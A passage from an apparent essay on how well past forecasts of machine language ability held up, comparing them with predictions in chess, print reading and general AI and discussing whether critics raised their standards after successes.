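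Other critics set standards that may be impossible to meet, but they did not raise them in response to success. Searle said in 1980 that even perfect answers in Chinese would not show understanding, and Hofstadter dismissed the Winograd test before any machine had passed it.

Asking the same people the same questions before and after a breakthrough would give better evidence. A new survey of NLP researchers could repeat the 2022 statement about whether a model trained only on text could understand language, and also ask which abilities would count as evidence. If respondents kept replacing abilities that models had acquired with ones that models still lacked, the complaint would be justified. The wording of Moore's surveys stayed the same for 24 years, but that isn't enough, because respondents could interpret "as accurate as the average transcriber" more strictly as recognizers improved.

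Dale noticed that ordinary users had come to expect more of language technology and had also become more tolerant of its mistakes. By 2019 people asked their smart speakers all kinds of questions they would not have expected a machine to answer in 1995, and they no longer found odd translations worth laughing at.

### Whether language was forecast worse than other areas

Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions about human-level AI shows how unreliable such forecasts are, though it doesn't directly explain why forecasts of language ability missed, because its predictions are about AI as a whole. Forecasts 50 years apart were common, and the experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts and like the 15 that had already failed. The details are rough because Armstrong had to reduce each prediction to a single year, sometimes from a phrase like "during this century."

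Armstrong and Sotala expected the forecasts to be poor, because people develop good judgment mainly when they quickly find out whether they were right. They also point out that it is much easier to predict when a project will be finished if it needs only hard work than if it needs a new idea. As an example of a problem that needs a new idea, they ask how anyone could estimate when mathematicians would settle the Riemann hypothesis.

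Forecasts in other areas were no better. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years for a computer to beat the champion, four times as long as Simon had predicted, while Turing's forecast took one and a half times as long as he had predicted to come true.

Machines that read print are another useful comparison, because recognizing letters requires little or no understanding of the text. In 1957 the translation researcher Edwin Reifler expected a device that could read a whole page at a glance in about two years. Bar-Hillel quoted this prediction in 1959 and reported that the best estimates were by then about five years. In 1963 Anthony Oettinger of Harvard still saw no versatile print reader coming. In 1976 Kurzweil introduced one that read books aloud to blind people.

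The surveys of AI researchers include language tasks among many others, but they don't help much in comparing areas of AI because few of the tasks have clear outcomes yet. They are also weak evidence of how individuals change their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* compared the same people's forecasts from 2016 and 2019, but for only 49 people on human-level AI and 41 on nearer milestones.

On this evidence, language forecasts were bad but probably no worse than other forecasts. Translation may have a worse reputation because the government agencies that funded it asked the National Academy of Sciences to review what their money had produced, while nobody commissioned a similar review of Simon's prediction that a computer would become chess champion.
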